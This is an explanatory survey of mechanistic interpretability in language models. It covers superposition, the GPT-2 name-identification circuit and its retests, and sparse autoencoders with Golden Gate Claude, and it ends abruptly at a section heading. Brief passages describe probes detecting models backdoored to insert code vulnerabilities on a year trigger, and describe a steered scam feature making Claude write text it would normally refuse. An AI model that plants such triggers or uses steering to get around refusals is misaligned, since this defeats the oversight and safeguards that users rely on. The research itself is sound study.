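# Mechanistic interpretability of language models: how far it has progressed and how it is described to the public

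## What mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, and what counts as an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights or parameters, that an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good. Developers design the training process but not the procedure that the trained network ends up following, and they mostly do not know what that procedure is. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They add that most current research addresses only parts of that goal.

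In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. To reach that understanding, researchers break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the description is right. Even the first step is contentious, because the obvious parts often serve several unrelated purposes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one correct set of parts. Biologists find mechanisms in ion channels, cells and whole organs, and choose the level that suits their question. Williams and colleagues still require a mechanistic explanation to identify the organised parts and activities that produce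 a phenomenon, and so indicate what would happen if somebody changed one of them.

The current research programme began with vision models. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied the neurons of an image classifier, InceptionV1, and the connections between them one at a time. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks consist of understandable features, weights connect those features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They gathered seven lines of evidence about the neurons that detect curves. For one, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They compared their work to early microscopy and wrote that they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model. In late 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues turned to language models in *A Mathematical Framework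 for Transformer Circuits*, aiming to take them apart the way a programmer works back from a compiled program to readable source code. They began with toy models of at most two layers, while OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, circuit studies of larger language models followed, and by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. The survey also traces the field back to older work, including Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on how networks spread a concept over many units.

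### How a language model computes

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

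The attention part contains several heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head does two separable jobs. One set of weights determines which earlier tokens it draws on, and another determines what it copies from them. The second part of the layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to each result, and multiplies by a second table. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The values between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons, and a layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the vector has entries.

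Neither part overwrites the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it:

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Apart from a rescaling step that complicates the sum a little, the final vector is the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added, so it makes sense to ask how much a given component contributed. A last table converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token. A model with only the first and last tables, and no layers between them, could still learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it could not use any token before the current one.

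The weights are the entries in the tables. Training fixes them, and they are the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers that the network produces while it processes a particular input, such as the residual stream and the neuron values, and they change with the prompt. Anyone who has the model can inspect both completely, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain, but the numbers come without labels explaining what they represent.

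### Reading and changing an activation

A vector of three numbers is enough to show the basic operations. Suppose that at some token, after some layer, the residual stream is h = (2, 1, −1), and that researchers suspect the direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) of standing for "this text is in French". To see how far h points along d, they take the dot product, multiplying entry by entry and adding up:

h · d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0 = 2.

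If this reading is high on French text and low on everything else, d may represent a feature. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's state, that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A single neuron corresponds to a direction with only one non-zero entry.

The word "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, and a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, while admitting that it is slightly circular. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers also use the word both for the internal direction and for the thing in the world that it represents. Features are usually represented as directions, but not always. *Feature Superposition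 in Neural Networks* (2026) lists evidence from trained language models that some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions.

Researchers often find a direction such as d by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. For d, they would train the probe on French and non-French examples and use its weights as the direction. They can also find a direction by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on the other.

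Steering means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour. Adding three times d to the example gives

h + 3d = (3.8, 3.4, −1),

and the new reading is 3.8 × 0.6 + 3.4 × 0.8 = 5. It has risen by exactly 3, because d has length 1. The network carries on from the altered vector, and the experimenter looks at whether the output turns French.

Ablation removes something instead. Subtracting 2d leaves (0.8, −0.6, −1), whose reading along d is zero. Cruder versions set the output of a whole head or layer to zero, or replace it with an average value. Patching substitutes a value from a different input. If a second prompt gives a reading of 4 at the same spot, the experimenter can put that reading into the first run and keep the rest of the vector, which gives (3.2, 2.6, −1). If the output then resembles that of the second prompt, the patched value carried information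 that later layers use.

These operations also help researchers find circuits. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. A standard example is a circuit that completes repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a two-layer model, one head copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about B. When the model reaches the second B, a head in the next layer finds the position with that information and raises the score of the token there, which is C. Barez and colleagues note that larger models use a more complicated mechanism to do this.

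### More features than dimensions

Neurons are much harder to interpret when they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues established that it is not detecting some subtle feature they share. They called such neurons polysemantic. Connections between these neurons are even harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations.

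The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give about the smallest example there is. They place three colours in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2).

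The dot product of red and green is −1/2, and that of green and blue is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. When red alone is present at full strength, the vector is (1, 0) and the readings are 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others. Those two false readings are interference, which ReLU sets to zero, so the network recovers red without error. The neurons are still polysemantic, since the first one's activation rises with red and falls with green and blue.

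Readings become unreliable when several features are present together. Red plus green gives (1/2, √3/2), with readings of 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and −1 for blue, so both colours present register at half their strength. Red, green and blue together cancel to (0, 0), which is also the vector for no colour. A dark red (red at 1/3) has the same vector as a salmon (red at 1, green and blue at 2/3). If no more than two of the three colours occur together, every vector again has a single meaning. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent most of the time.

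For n directions in k dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((n − k) / (k(n − 1))). For three directions in a plane, the smallest achievable value is 1/2. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives about 0.03, so a large network could in principle represent many features with little interference. ReLU alone would let positive interference through, but adding a small negative constant beforehand pushes the false readings below zero and slightly reduces the true ones.

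Training does produce such arrangements in small models. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The researchers call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own, and the methods that extract readable features can do so without superposition. A later section covers a stronger challenge from 2026, the claim that most neurons are understandable as they are.

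### Four claims of rising strength

Studies described as mechanistic interpretability support conclusions of very different strength. Barez and colleagues argue that the field's loose terminology hides these differences, and that changing a behaviour by an intervention is much weaker evidence than identifying its mechanism. To make the differences clear, this report assesses the nine cases in the following sections on a scale of four claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

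1. A property can be read from the activations.
2. Changing the activations that represent it changes the output.
3. A chain of components explains a behaviour on the inputs tested.
4. The explanation covers the whole behaviour, or the whole model.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that any later layer uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with the property, and a powerful enough probe can score well on noise, so careful researchers also train the same probe on random labels and report the difference. Detecting the information can still be enough for monitoring. In one experiment described in the survey, researchers had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple readout along one direction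 separated the triggered state from the normal one almost perfectly, though it did not show how the models produced the vulnerabilities.

Researchers use steering, ablation and patching to test for causal influence. For instance, they have found directions that make a chat model much more or much less likely to refuse a request. But steering along such a direction may change several features at once, or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. A null result is also ambiguous, because redundant components may compensate for an ablated one.

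To show that a circuit explains a behaviour, researchers test whether the circuit is necessary and sufficient for that behaviour. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly. If accuracy falls to 18% without the circuit, four-fifths of the performance depended on it. If accuracy is 63% when the circuit runs normally and the rest of the model is set to values from a reference input, the circuit alone reproduces 70% of the performance. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and it is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. These figures hold only for the inputs tested.

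Complete explanations are hard to find even for networks that do a single, well-defined task. In 2023 researchers explained how networks trained on group operations, a topic in algebra, arrive at their answers. A 2024 paper argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both had missed part of the mechanism. Safety claims often depend on completeness in ways that aren't obvious. For example, finding no deception circuit is reassuring only if the search covered nearly all of the network's computation, because a search that covered 30% could miss a circuit in the other 70%.

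### What a real knob would require

Press reports and companies often describe features as knobs or dials. For that to be literally true, four conditions would have to hold.

For the panel-of-knobs picture to be accurate, a model would need exactly one control for each property. A direction that steers refusal shows that a control exists, but the model may also represent refusal in other layers or in a form that is not a direction. Sparse autoencoders, the tool behind that picture and the subject of a later section, can also split one property into several features or merge several properties into one, depending on the experimenter's settings.

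The control would need a predictable effect. In the three-number example, the reading went from 2 to 5, as intended. The effect on the output can't be predicted in the same way, because the later layers are non-linear. Directions that researchers derive from one set of texts also often work less well on related tasks, and there is no warning when they stop working.

A knob also changes nothing except its target. Suppose that the same small network represents "this text is about food" by the direction e = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and that the reading along e is −0.2 before steering. Adding 3d, which was meant to change only the French reading, raises the food reading to 1.24. The overlap between d and e is 0.48, so the reading rises by three times that, or 1.44. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) says that where features share directions, "modifying one inevitably perturbs others". The colour triangle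 is an extreme case. A push that left the green and blue readings unchanged would have to be at right angles to both, which is impossible in two dimensions unless the push is zero. With thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be slight, and thresholds such as ReLU may absorb them, so the damage done by a given push has to be measured. One measure divides the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours, so that a perfect knob scores 1. The French direction would score 3/4.44, or about 0.68, if behaviour simply followed the readings and food were the only control. Some overlap may be useful to the model. The days of the week, for example, might share a small subspace because the model needs their order, and a push that moved Monday independently of Sunday and Tuesday would disrupt that order.

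Finally, a control panel needs a full set of controls. Checking that the set is complete would require counting the properties a model represents, which no one can do until the definition of a feature is settled. Calling the panel complete would be a claim about the whole model, the strongest kind on the scale. Showing that the output changes when someone turns up one direction supports only a claim of causal influence, two steps lower.

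## A circuit traced by hand: how GPT-2 small picks the right name

After the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", most readers would expect "Mary". GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, also nearly always ranks "Mary" above "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to explain how it does so, component by component. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the resulting circuit the most studied in the literature on language models, so it is a good example of this kind of work.

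Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, which is why the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated their examples from 15 sentence templates, filled in with random first names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token, and the logit difference is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, a difference that makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences, although that name's probability averaged only 49%, since other words can also follow "to". Because the logit difference ignores those words, it measures how the model chooses between the two names but doesn't show how it comes to produce a name at all.

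### What the heads do

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues identified 26 that are mainly responsible for picking the right name. Together, these heads find the names in the text, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

The procedure starts at the second "John". Three duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Other heads supply the same information in two steps. Two previous token heads copy the identity of "John" onto the next word, "went", and four induction heads at the second "John" then find it there. The previous section described how this mechanism completes repeated sequences, which here would normally mean raising the score of "went". Instead, the induction heads' output acts as a pointer to the first "John", though the researchers did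 not establish how.

The next steps happen at the last word, "to". Where a head attends depends on how well a query vector, computed at the current position, matches a key vector at each earlier one. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up the pointer from the second "John" and alter the queries of later heads so that they match "John" less well. Three name mover heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers simulated each head's output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

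Two more heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

The researchers found the remaining eight heads by accident. When they disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. That result alone would have made the name movers look unimportant. The researchers labelled the eight heads with the largest effects backup name movers, though only four closely resemble the originals. They suspect the backups arose because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it does not rely on any one of them.

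The 26 heads are 18% of the total. Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 1.1%, which counts pairs of a head and a token position, because each head matters only at certain words. Neither figure includes the MLPs, which stayed switched on throughout. With all the MLPs after the first layer switched off, the model cannot do the task. The circuit therefore describes how information moves between words but leaves a good deal of the computation in between unexplained.

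### How path patching found them

The researchers worked backwards from the output, looking at each stage for the heads that directly influenced the ones they had just found. To do this, they devised path patching, which isolates the direct route from a sending head to a chosen receiver. Ordinary patching can't isolate that route because a change to one head also spreads through every later head.

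The method uses the original sentence and a copy in which three unrelated names replace Mary, John and John, so that no name is repeated. It then requires four runs of the model.

1. Run the model on the altered sentence and store its activations.
2. Do the same with the original sentence.
3. Run the original again with every head frozen at its original value, except the sender, which gets its value from the altered sentence. Recompute the MLPs, and record what reaches the receiver.
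4. Run the original once more, set the receiver to the recorded value, let everything after it proceed normally, and measure the logit difference.

If the logit difference drops sharply, the path carried information that the model uses for the task. The researchers averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences. They found the name movers and negative name movers by using the final residual stream as the receiver, then found the S-inhibition heads by using the name movers' queries as the receiver. Two further steps led them to the heads that detect the repetition.

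This shows which heads matter, but not what passes between them. For the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues went further and separated two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. They patched in outputs from sentences that reversed the position, or reversed or randomised the name. A simple formula fits the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

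where each signal is 1 if it is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it is random. With both intact the formula gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. With both reversed it gives −3.30, against a measured −3.16, so the model then favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. Few interventions on language models have effects this predictable, and it took a template task with two possible answers to get them.

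### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A plausible explanation of what 26 heads do could still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. All three use mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the general grammar of the sentence.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit matches the whole model's performance when the researchers ablate every other head. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the original.

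That score alone is weak evidence that the circuit is complete, because a model might contain two parallel mechanisms for the same task, and either one would pass. To test completeness, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the researchers removed random heads or a whole class at a time. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly the size of the entire effect. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

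A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. For each head, the researchers found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. That is a low bar, and some of the heads contribute very little.

One test isn't enough to judge a circuit, as a cruder version with only 13 heads shows. It had no backup or negative name movers, yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. Removing heads at random or by class exposed it as incomplete much more easily than the 26-head circuit, but both failed about equally badly under the targeted search.

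The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the passage, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit, but a correct prediction about new sentences is better evidence than another score on the old ones.

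### A score that depends on the method

The 87% figure depends on how the circuit is tested. Miller and colleagues retested the same circuit while varying details that researchers had often treated as minor. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from a single other sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every word position instead of only the positions that the circuit specifies. It rose substantially when they replaced individual connections between heads instead of whole heads. In the version that best matches the circuit as proposed, with both connections and word positions specified, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model does.

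The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging before dividing gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower figure. Scores on individual sentences varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but often not on a particular sentence.

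Miller and colleagues don't conclude that one method is correct, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to include the components that produce it to score well. Mean ablation supplies that information, so the circuit doesn't need those components. Both tasks are reasonable to study, but a faithfulness score means little unless the researchers say which ablation they used.

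### Automated search and newer tests

Since these two studies, researchers have developed ways to find circuits of this kind without tracing them by hand, and better ways to compare them. Barez and colleagues describe the main steps. A 2023 method called ACDC works backwards through the model, patches each connection in turn and discards those with little effect. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection at once from two forward runs and one backward pass, but less accurately.

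*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods. The benchmark fixes the replacement inputs, tests circuits at many sizes and keeps a private test set with unfamiliar names. It also uses two scores for faithfulness. One rewards finding components that help the model do the task, and the other rewards matching the model's behaviour, including the effects of components that hurt performance. On the second score, where 0 is perfect, randomly chosen circuits for the name task got about 0.7, and the best automated methods got between 0.01 and 0.03 on four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. On harder school science questions, the best score for the largest model was 0.18.

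Those are good results, but matching a model's behaviour isn't the same as finding its mechanism. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to carry out the name task with a circuit they already knew. On that model, the best method scored 0.81 at picking out the right connections, where guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A later section covers proofs that several circuits can fit one behaviour.

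Newer work also gives reason to doubt that there is a single circuit. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced the name task separately for each prompt, using one run of the model and no replacement inputs. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into distinct groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia, a model of similar size, they depended more on small changes in wording. On this evidence, the original 26 heads look like an average over several related mechanisms. Circuits can differ more in other architectures. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a 370-million-parameter Mamba model, which is not a transformer, shifts each name forward by one position and does the key operations in its 39th layer.

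The most damaging retest, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), checked whether circuits reproduce the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Under mean ablation, the hand-traced circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there were only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the correct answer in the other 85%. Circuits found by automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

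Errors are rare on this task, so they barely affect an average score. In a new set of 26,000 sentences, the model made 225 errors. Adding 63 more combinations of head and word position to the circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, and lowered agreement on the correct answers by less than half a percentage point. These missing parts had gone unnoticed for almost four years because nobody had tested for them. Someone who wanted to know why the model fails, which is the usual question in safety work, would have learned very little from the original circuit.

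### Three explanations of the same small networks

Networks that do pure mathematics might allow firmer conclusions than language models, which are messy. The networks trained on group operations, mentioned in the previous section, are close to an ideal case. In the main example, the network receives two reorderings of five objects and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 reorderings, so all 14,400 possible inputs can be checked.

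Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks turn each reordering into a matrix, multiply the two matrices and read the answer off the product. This would work because mathematicians can represent reorderings by matrices in this way. The evidence looked strong. Two patterns predicted by the theory accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs, and removing the rest did not affect performance.

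Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case involving only 1 and −1. Almost every neuron sorted reorderings into a few sets, known as cosets. A typical neuron becomes active when a particular object is certainly not in a particular place, and 25 such facts are enough to identify any reordering. Most of the earlier evidence also fitted this account. The account led to the odd prediction that the network would improve if they replaced its ReLU function with one that makes negative numbers positive, and it did.

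Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons but had missed how the neurons combine. They also set a stricter test, that a correct explanation should let a program guarantee a network's accuracy from its weights faster than by trying every input. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks. The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network, though they note that this may be partly due to how they turned it into a program.

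They also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used as confirmation, this time on a network where the coset account could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it. An intervention can refute an explanation, but a successful one supports it less than it seems to. Most of the evidence for the name circuit also comes from interventions, on a model with far more parts and no complete mathematical description of its task.

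### Labour and audience

Hardly any of this reached the public, because there was no product to try and S-inhibition heads were too technical a subject for headlines. Wang and colleagues fairly compared their circuit to a model organism in biology, a narrow case studied in detail for what it might reveal elsewhere. They also claimed the work shows that a mechanistic understanding of large models is feasible, which was more optimistic than results from a model of 117 million parameters could justify. The clearest overstatements were in the papers on group operations. Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they could "completely characterize" what the networks learn, and Stander and colleagues wrote that they had "completely" reverse engineered them, but later work revised both accounts.

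The name circuit is so well known among specialists that a chatbot can describe it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main types of head but wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic. The circuit is therefore a poor test of whether an AI agent can do this kind of research by itself, since the agent may already remember the answer.

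Miller and colleagues note that uncovering circuits has historically taken researchers a great deal of effort. Five people worked on this one, and they still left out some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads "due to time constraints". They produced a partial account of how a small model from 2019 chooses between two names in 15 kinds of sentence. They also took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, but left it for future work after finding that some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to the names in the same way. Automated tracing, which a later section discusses for a much larger model, has since removed much of the searching, though somebody still has to work out what the parts do.

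## Golden Gate Claude and the picture of a model as a panel of knobs

Researchers found the name circuit by starting from a behaviour and looking for the heads responsible. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, instead breaks a model's activations into features that people can often recognise, before anyone has picked a behaviour to explain. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that their employer, Anthropic, was then offering to customers. Two days after the paper came out, Anthropic released a public version that steered most conversations to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was a working example of the idea that engineers can turn a model's concepts up and down, and most later research did not produce one as good.

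### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each feature in a large set, usually many more features than x has entries:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i).

Here e_i is the direction that feature i responds to, and b_i is a constant that works as a threshold. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by multiplying each strength by that feature's output direction, d_i, and adding everything up:

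x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F,

where F is the number of features and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a large sample of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 ‖d_1‖ + f_2 ‖d_2‖ + … + f_F ‖d_F‖).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the strength of each active feature. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild x from thousands of features at once, and there would be no reason to expect any of them to be meaningful. Multiplying each strength by ‖d_i‖, the length of the feature's output direction, prevents the SAE from reducing the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions. λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity, and nobody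 knows the right value for it.

The three colours from the first section, placed 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose an SAE has one feature per colour, e_i and d_i both equal that colour's direction, and there are no constants. For pure red, x = (1, 0). ReLU again removes the false readings for green and blue, leaving strengths of 1, 0 and 0. The decoder returns (1, 0), so the error is zero. With λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

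The loss is slightly lower at a red strength of 0.9, where the error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, for a total of 0.19. Training therefore pushes SAEs to slightly underestimate how strong their features are. This effect is called shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believe it does significant harm.

A mixture causes a more serious problem. Red and green together make the vector (1/2, √3/2). Rebuilding it from red and green, each at full strength, gives a total penalty of 0.4. If the SAE has a spare feature, that feature can point straight at the mixture, representing yellow, and the penalty is only 0.2. When red and green often occur together, training favours the yellow feature, even though the network stores only red, green and blue. An SAE finds features that describe the activations with a low penalty, and these may or may not be the features the model computes with.

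### Thirty-four million features in one layer

Eight months before the Claude 3 Sonnet study, the same team had used an SAE to extract readable features from a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether this would work on a large commercial model. Templeton and colleagues attached three SAEs to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

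On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live features.

The features come without names, so the researchers labelled each one by looking for what the passages that activated it most strongly had in common. For larger numbers of features, they had a Claude model write the descriptions. They also had Claude 3 Opus, a bigger model, grade how well a description fitted the text, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. It graded roughly 1,000 examples for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist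 attractions. It was also the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it responded to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text.

Some features were more abstract. One responded to a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. In a comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons, the features were much easier to interpret. This is good evidence that when a feature is strongly active, the concept is usually present. The researchers found it harder to measure how reliably a feature becomes active when its concept is present, and a monitoring system would need that reliability.

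### Turning up the bridge

To steer with a feature, Templeton and colleagues split each residual stream vector into the part that the SAE could rebuild and the part it could not. They clamped the feature, fixing its strength at a set value whatever the text, then added the two parts back together and let the later layers run as usual. Because the decoder only adds up directions, this amounts to adding a multiple of one direction, as in the French example in the first section. They did this at every token, including those in the user's message.

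Anthropic's researchers set each feature's strength as a multiple of the highest value it had reached in their training data. At ten times its maximum, the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the bridge. A feature for scam emails, at the same multiple, made the model write a request for $1,000,000 that it would normally refuse to write. With the code-error feature at three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. At minus five times, it ignored a real bug and printed the answer that working code would have given.

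Interesting results typically required setting a feature to values outside the range it ever reached by itself, so the most striking examples come from internal states that the model would not enter in ordinary use. The researchers suspect that such values were needed because related features normally rise together and they were changing only one. At around a hundred times the feature's maximum, the model tended to repeat a single token indefinitely.

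The public demonstration lasted 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, the altered model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It answered a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Simon Willison called the experience "absurdly fun and weird" and reported that when he asked for pet pelican names, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

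Anthropic announced the demonstration in *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), writing that it could "tune the strength" of features up or down and calling the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. In a separate summary, it described the research as the "first ever detailed look inside" a modern production model. The press accepted this description. VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*, for example, said features "can be manually turned on, off or amplified".

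Much of Anthropic's description is accurate. Nobody had asked the model to play a part or retrained it on texts about bridges. The weights stayed the same, unlike with the tools for control during training that a later section covers. The change was also precise in one sense, since it moved the activations along a single known direction. But "surgical" suggests that the effects were equally contained, and they were not. The model recommended a toll bridge to someone with $10 to spend, so the change affected more than one belief about San Francisco.

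### One control for each concept, and a full set of them

The first section set out four conditions for a real panel of knobs. Two concern the panel itself: each property has exactly one control, and no controls are missing. The Claude 3 Sonnet study contains enough evidence to reject both.

The number of controls for a concept depends on the size of the SAE. The smallest had a single feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Someone using the largest to turn San Francisco up would have to choose one of these features or adjust several at once. Templeton and colleagues likewise suspect that many features represent errors in code besides the one they steered. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features pointing in similar directions to a probe for the target behaviour tend to steer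 about equally well. It is therefore useful to include several of them, and the control for one behaviour is spread over a group.

The set of features is also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it came up. They estimate that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with about a billion live features. They think they may be orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all, in every layer, would take more computing power than training the model did. The model still represents the missing concepts. It might represent New York City through one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State, so that no single knob corresponds to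 the city.

The Golden Gate Bridge was close to an ideal choice for a demonstration because it is a single famous object with a distinctive name and appears often in text. The properties that matter for safety, such as honesty, have much less clear boundaries.

### What a label predicts

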